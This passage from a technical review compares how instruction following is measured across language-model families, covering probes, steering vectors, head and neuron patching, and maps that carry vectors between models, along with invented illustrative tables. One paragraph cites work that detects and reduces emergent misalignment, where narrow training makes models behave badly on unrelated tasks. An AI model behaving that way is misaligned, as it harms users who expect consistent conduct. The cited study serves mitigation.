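They report the same contrast between heads and neurons in all three additional families, and conclude that the organisation is a general property of instruction-tuned models. That conclusion goes too far, although the repeated contrast is encouraging. Suppose one model has 500 early neurons that detect the request for capitals and 500 late neurons that produce them, while in another model all 1,000 important neurons are late. Restoring the top-ranked neurons could have a large effect in both, and a test that pools all layers wouldn't distinguish them.

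The method may also explain part of the contrast, because weight patching restores heads less completely than neurons in every family. The paper plots the results for these families without stating values in the text, so it doesn't compare the strength of the contrast across families numerically.

### Where the evidence is missing

The table shows which studies have applied four tests to which models. It leaves out cue-following and tasks learned from examples. A dash means that no study in the table ran that test on that model, though other studies may have.

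| Model | Probe for compliance | Steering towards an instruction | State or head outputs from a whole-task instruction | Heads and neurons behind a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Heo and colleagues | – | – | – |
| Llama 2 13B | Heo and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | – | Sun and colleagues, by stage |
| Llama 3.2 3B | – | Sun and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues | Sun and colleagues, by stage |
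| Llama 3.1 8B | Rocchetti and Ferrara | He and colleagues; Sun and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues | Sun and colleagues, by stage |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rocchetti and Ferrara | Stolfo and colleagues; He and colleagues | – | Sun and colleagues, all layers pooled |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | Stolfo and colleagues; He and colleagues; Xie | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Rocchetti and Ferrara | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | – | – | – | Sun and colleagues, all layers pooled |
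| Mistral 7B | Heo and colleagues | Stolfo and colleagues | – | Sun and colleagues, all layers pooled |
| Phi-3 Mini | Heo and colleagues | Stolfo and colleagues | – | – |
| OLMo 2 1B | – | – | Bigoulaeva and colleagues | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | – | – | Bigoulaeva and colleagues; Davidson and colleagues | – |

Half of the table's cells are empty, and only Llama 3.1 8B has an entry in every column. Of the two proposals that combine a direction with a circuit, Sun and colleagues developed one on Llama with formatting constraints, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues developed the other on OLMo with whole tasks. If the two proposals disagree, the cause could be the family, the kind of instruction or the method.

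Every model in the table is a dense transformer, which passes each token through all its neurons, and none has more than 13 billion parameters. The findings may not carry over to other designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, and an instruction could change which ones it picks. Models without attention have no heads to serve as the middle stage. A reasoning model may write "the user wants capitals" in its reasoning just before the reply, which would make the state at the end of the prompt less important. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* probed GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model, but it tested for success at tasks rather than instruction following.

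There is also little evidence on larger models. Gupta and colleagues measured the influence of cues in models of up to 70 billion parameters. In Tulu 3 70B, the final stage of reinforcement learning did not change that influence. But that stage changed the model's weights 45 times less than it did in the 8B version, so the result doesn't show that larger models resist the effect.

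## How to tell a real difference between families from a difference in measurement

If a researcher can steer a Llama model into writing in capitals but the same procedure fails in a Qwen model, Qwen may follow the instruction by a different mechanism, or the procedure may suit Llama better. To tell which, she needs to know how each model's design and training affect her tests.

### Width, depth and the length of the state

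Width affects any test that compares directions. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.033 in Qwen2.5 0.5B, about twice the value in the much wider Llama 3.1 8B. A cosine of 0.05 between the capitals and JSON directions would be about three times the typical chance value in Llama but only one and a half times in Qwen. The real chance values are probably higher, because a model's states vary more along some directions than others. She can estimate them in each model by shuffling the labels on her prompts and recomputing the directions.

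The number of layers in a model affects any test that picks one. Layer 14 is 44% of the way through a 32-layer model, but 29% of the way through a 48-layer one. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested whether layers at the same relative depth correspond. They trained a network to predict one model's states from another's at the last token of the same prompt, for 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The network predicts each layer's state from a weighted mix of the other model's layers, so the weights show which layers match.

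The network that predicted one model's state from another's put much of its weight near the same relative depth, spread over a band of neighbouring layers. Between models of similar size, the true state was the nearest match to the prediction for 83% of test prompts, compared with 73% when the network could use only the layer at the same relative depth. Neighbouring layers hold similar states anyway, so the band may not mean that a function is spread over several layers. Predictions involving Gemma were the worst, but the study included only one Gemma model. Relative depth is a reasonable first guess, but researchers should still test a range of layers.

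Steering depends most on the length of the state. Models rescale the state before passing it to their attention heads and neurons, so the effect of an added vector depends on its size relative to the state. In this invented example, states have a typical length of 20 in model A and 200 in model B. The table shows the share of replies in capitals and, in brackets, the added vector's size relative to the typical state.

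| Length of added vector | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6% (4% of typical length) | 2% (0.4%) |
| 8 | 60% (40%) | 6% (4%) |
| 80 | Broken text (400%) | 58% (40%) |

If she adds a vector of length 8 to both models, she'll conclude that only A has a usable capitals direction. If she instead scales the vector to 40% of the typical length in each model, they respond almost equally. Unlike a fixed multiplier, the method of Stolfo and colleagues avoids much of this problem, because it uses projections that occur in the model itself to set the distance.

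Scaling each push by the length of the model's state isn't always enough to make families comparable. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, but used fractions ten times smaller in Gemma, where the states are far longer. Gemma may need smaller fractions because much of the length comes from a component common to every state. For example, if plain requests have the state (100, 3) and requests for capitals have (100, 5), a push of 10% of the length is about 10 units, five times the difference between the two states.

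Sadeghi and Becker therefore also measured the side effect of each push, which is how much it changes the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. Within each model, they compared directions at the same level of side effect. But they set a separate side-effect limit for each model, so comparing steering strength between families would require a common limit.

A comparison between families must also use the same type of direction for each. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best as a probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did when the side effect was the same size. Steering Llama with a difference in means and Qwen with a probe direction could therefore make the families appear to differ.

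### Plausible causes that still need testing

Several architectural differences could disturb tests of instruction following, but the studies discussed so far have not isolated their effects.

One source of measurement differences between families is where they apply normalisation. Llama models rescale the input to each attention block and MLP. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 rescale the output before adding it to the residual stream, which can distort experiments that remove individual heads. Suppose two heads in one layer output (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their sum has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher removes the first head, rescaling turns the second head's output into (0, 1), so its contribution rises from 0.8 to 1. The researcher can prevent this by keeping the scaling factor from the unmodified run.

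Shared keys and values mainly affect weight patching, because Sun and colleagues leave them out when they copy a head. In the one partial test of whether this matters, Gupta and colleagues found that copying the base model's shared keys and values into Tulu 3 8B barely changed how often it followed misleading cues, but they tested only one behaviour in one model.

In some models, certain layers attend only to nearby tokens, which could hide the heads that route an instruction. The local layers of Gemma 2 have a window of 4,096 tokens, enough to cover the Messi prompt and a long reply. If the window were 128 tokens, the words "capital letters" would fall outside it partway through the reply. Heads in local layers could then get the instruction only from nearer tokens that hold a copy of it. A patching test that scores only the first word of the reply would miss this change, so she should score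 later words too.

In a mixture-of-experts model such as GPT-OSS-20B, expert routing would affect the ranking of neurons, because a neuron does nothing for tokens that the router sends to other experts. If a neuron raises the score for capitals by 0.4 when its expert is active, but the router picks that expert for one token in eight, the neuron's average effect across all tokens is 0.05. A researcher would need to rank neurons separately by their effect on the tokens that reach them. Steering could also change the routing, so the researcher should repeat the test with the original routes held fixed.

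Tokenisation affects methods that intervene at every token. If "MESSI" is two tokens in one model and four in another, steering every token means intervening on that word twice as often in the second model. Scores should therefore count words or letters, not tokens. Different tokenisers also make it hard to pair the states of two models token by token. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, call this a major obstacle to transferring vectors between families. Sadeghi and Becker, and Sudakov and colleagues, avoided this problem by comparing states only at the end of a text.

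### Chat templates and training recipes

Gupta and colleagues found direct evidence that chat templates can change a model's behaviour. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B a multiple-choice question after eight ordinary dialogue turns, and compared the result with the same text written without chat roles. They used only questions the model could answer correctly in both formats. A misleading cue changed the answer 46% of the time after the chat turns and never after the text without roles. In Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 17% and zero. They had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the comparisons need repeating.

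The same could happen with instructions. Researchers often record, steer or patch states at the template's marker tokens, so a difference in templates can affect all their tests. Running each model with its own template and again in plain text would show how much of a difference between models depends on the format.

The training recipe matters too, as the gap between Tulu 3 8B and Meta's tuned Llama showed. Elcock and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on sample solutions shifted their scores by an average of 4.7 points, but only 2.3 points with a strong penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The experiment doesn't show whether the recipe also changes the mechanism for following instructions.

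### Carrying a vector within one family

A vector from Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, but a state in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 and one in Qwen2.5 0.5B has 896, so a researcher can't add the vector directly to a state in either model. Models trained from different random weights also use different coordinates, so equal widths would not solve the problem. For example, the direction (1, 0) might represent capitals in one model and French in another.

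The usual solution is to run both models on the same ordinary texts and fit a matrix M and an offset b that predict one model's state from the other's:

state in B ≈ M · (state in A) + b

A steering vector v in A is a difference between two states, so the map's offset cancels and the corresponding vector in B is Mv. To use A's probe on B, the researcher applies the reverse map to convert B's states into A's coordinates.

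Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions between the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used the maps to transfer vectors that make a model reply in a given language between the two models. They tested 20 languages on IFEval requests with the instructions removed. The table shows the percentage of replies in the target language for five of those languages.

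| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Italian | 69 | 60 | 7 | 56 |

Languages that are common in web text generally transferred better. The French and Italian results show how comparisons between families could mislead. The 9B model's own vectors almost never worked for these languages, but vectors from the smaller model did. The 9B model could evidently be steered into both languages, so its own vectors must have failed because of how they were built or applied. If the researcher had tested only those vectors, she might have concluded that the 9B model has no usable direction for French.

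Vectors for written instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues built them with Stolfo and colleagues' method and transferred them between the instruction-tuned versions of the same two models. A transferred vector sometimes matched the receiving model's own vector but never outperformed it, and transfer from the small model to the large one was generally weak. Instructions about upper and lower case were the easiest to transfer.

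Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat markers hurt the transfer. They computed the vectors at the end of the prompt, after markers that do not occur in the web text used to fit the maps. Some vectors also came from only about ten pairs of prompts, so they were noisy before the transfer. Web text does contain passages in capitals, so the maps may have learned how each model represents capitalised text rather than a request for it. That could explain why case transferred best. Refitting the maps on chat conversations would test both ideas.

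Bello and colleagues also worked with Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took features for capital letters, dogs and French from a sparse autoencoder on the smaller model and used them to steer the larger one. Mapping the features directly worked better than mapping the smaller model's full state. In separate multiple-choice tests, vectors mapped from the smaller model and the larger model's own vectors had highly correlated effects. But for vectors taken from full states, their formula adds the offset b, which should cancel, so every mapped vector includes the same extra push, whatever behaviour it is for. Mapping a random vector in the same way would show how much this push contributes.

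*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a map between the vectors that two models use to score the tokens in their vocabularies. Steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, converted with this map, also steered the 8-billion-parameter model, mostly with effects similar to those of the original vectors. Fitting the map requires pairing the models' tokens, which is easy within a family but harder between families with different vocabularies.

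### Carrying a vector between families

Sadeghi and Becker provide the most direct comparison between families. They fitted maps between their three models on 12,800 neutral texts, then used the maps to transfer probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment. Each transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. For example, if the receiving model's probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the transferred one 0.90, the share would be 0.40 ÷ 0.46, or 87%, because chance is 0.50.

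Steering vectors carried over from another model had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this share was smaller than the corresponding share for probes, measured by AUROC. The gap is partly due to the scale, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and the original probes were already close to it. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes still did better in nine of the 12 comparisons. By criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine comparisons were inconclusive.

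The maps could account for some of the loss, because they predicted 48% to 70% of the variation in states on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The experiment used no chat templates or formatting instructions, so an instruction vector might do worse.

A vector carried from one model to another can also change behaviour for reasons that aren't specific to its direction. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied directions linked to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour on unrelated tasks. Directions carried from another model substantially reduced the behaviour in six of 12 tests. But all of these directions failed the control tests, so the effect can't be attributed to the particular direction used. The receiving models may have been sensitive to many kinds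 of change in their activations. Directions built within a model outperformed the controls in three of four families.

A good control should therefore test the map between models as well as the vector it carries. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares carried vectors with the receiving model's own vectors, random directions and vectors carried by a map fitted to wrongly paired concepts. It tests concepts not used to fit the map and scales each push by the typical length of the receiving model's states.

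If a capitals vector from Llama passed such controls in Qwen, it would show that Qwen's later layers respond to a state that corresponds to Llama's. This would be good evidence that the two models share a final stage, but it would not show that Qwen forms this state when it reads "in capital letters", or that similar neurons and heads produce it. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the map between the models could be poor. The researcher could check the map by using it to transfer a German vector. If that worked, the map would work for at least some behaviours.

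### A matched comparison

To compare how two families follow the instruction to write in capitals, the researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose models of similar size and test them on the same requests. Keep only the requests that every model can answer in capitals, so that a lack of ability doesn't look like a different mechanism.
2. Use the same contrasts and held-out wordings in every model. Run each prompt in plain text and in the model's own chat template.
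3. Compute probes and steering vectors afresh in each model, with the same number of prompts for choosing the layer and strength. Scale the vectors by the typical length of the state, then compare results at the same side effect.
4. Test every layer and plot the results by relative depth. Compare the whole curves, because the single best layer can change with a few prompts.
5. Match heads by what they do. For example, compare how many heads attend to the instruction, how much each adds along the capitals direction, and how many she must remove to halve compliance.
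6. Include base models and at least three sizes from each family. If possible, add two tuned models with the same base but different training recipes.
7. Repeat every intervention with random vectors of the same length and random heads from the same layers. Do this separately in each model, because some are more sensitive to any disturbance.

The number of models limits what researchers can conclude about families, however many prompts they use. Suppose the best steering layer is deeper in all three Qwen models than in all three Llama models. If family made no difference, the two groups would still separate completely, in either direction, one time in ten. With four models from each family, the chance would fall to about one in 35. Models within a family also share much of their design and training data, so even complete separation wouldn't identify which shared feature was responsible.

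Two interventions would best distinguish the possible mechanisms. The first holds the model's projection on the capitals direction at its usual level for plain requests. The second stops the tokens of the reply from attending to the words "in capital letters". If a model relies on a compact state formed before the reply, only the first intervention should stop the capitals. If it looks the instruction up again for each word without using that direction, only the second should.

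| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The difference disappears after matching strength, side effect, template or competence | A difference in measurement |
| Both families respond alike to the two interventions, and their heads and neurons play similar roles at similar relative depths | The same mechanism |
| Both families need the capitals state, but one forms it with a few heads and the other with many, or at a consistently different depth | The same plan with different parts |
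| The first intervention stops capitals only in one family, and the second stops them only in the other | Different mechanisms |
| In one family, no intervention does better than its random controls | Undecided for that family |

To show that the mechanisms differ, a researcher needs a positive result in each family. If the capitals direction matters in Llama but nothing she tries has a specific effect in Qwen, she has found part of Llama's mechanism but hasn't yet found Qwen's.
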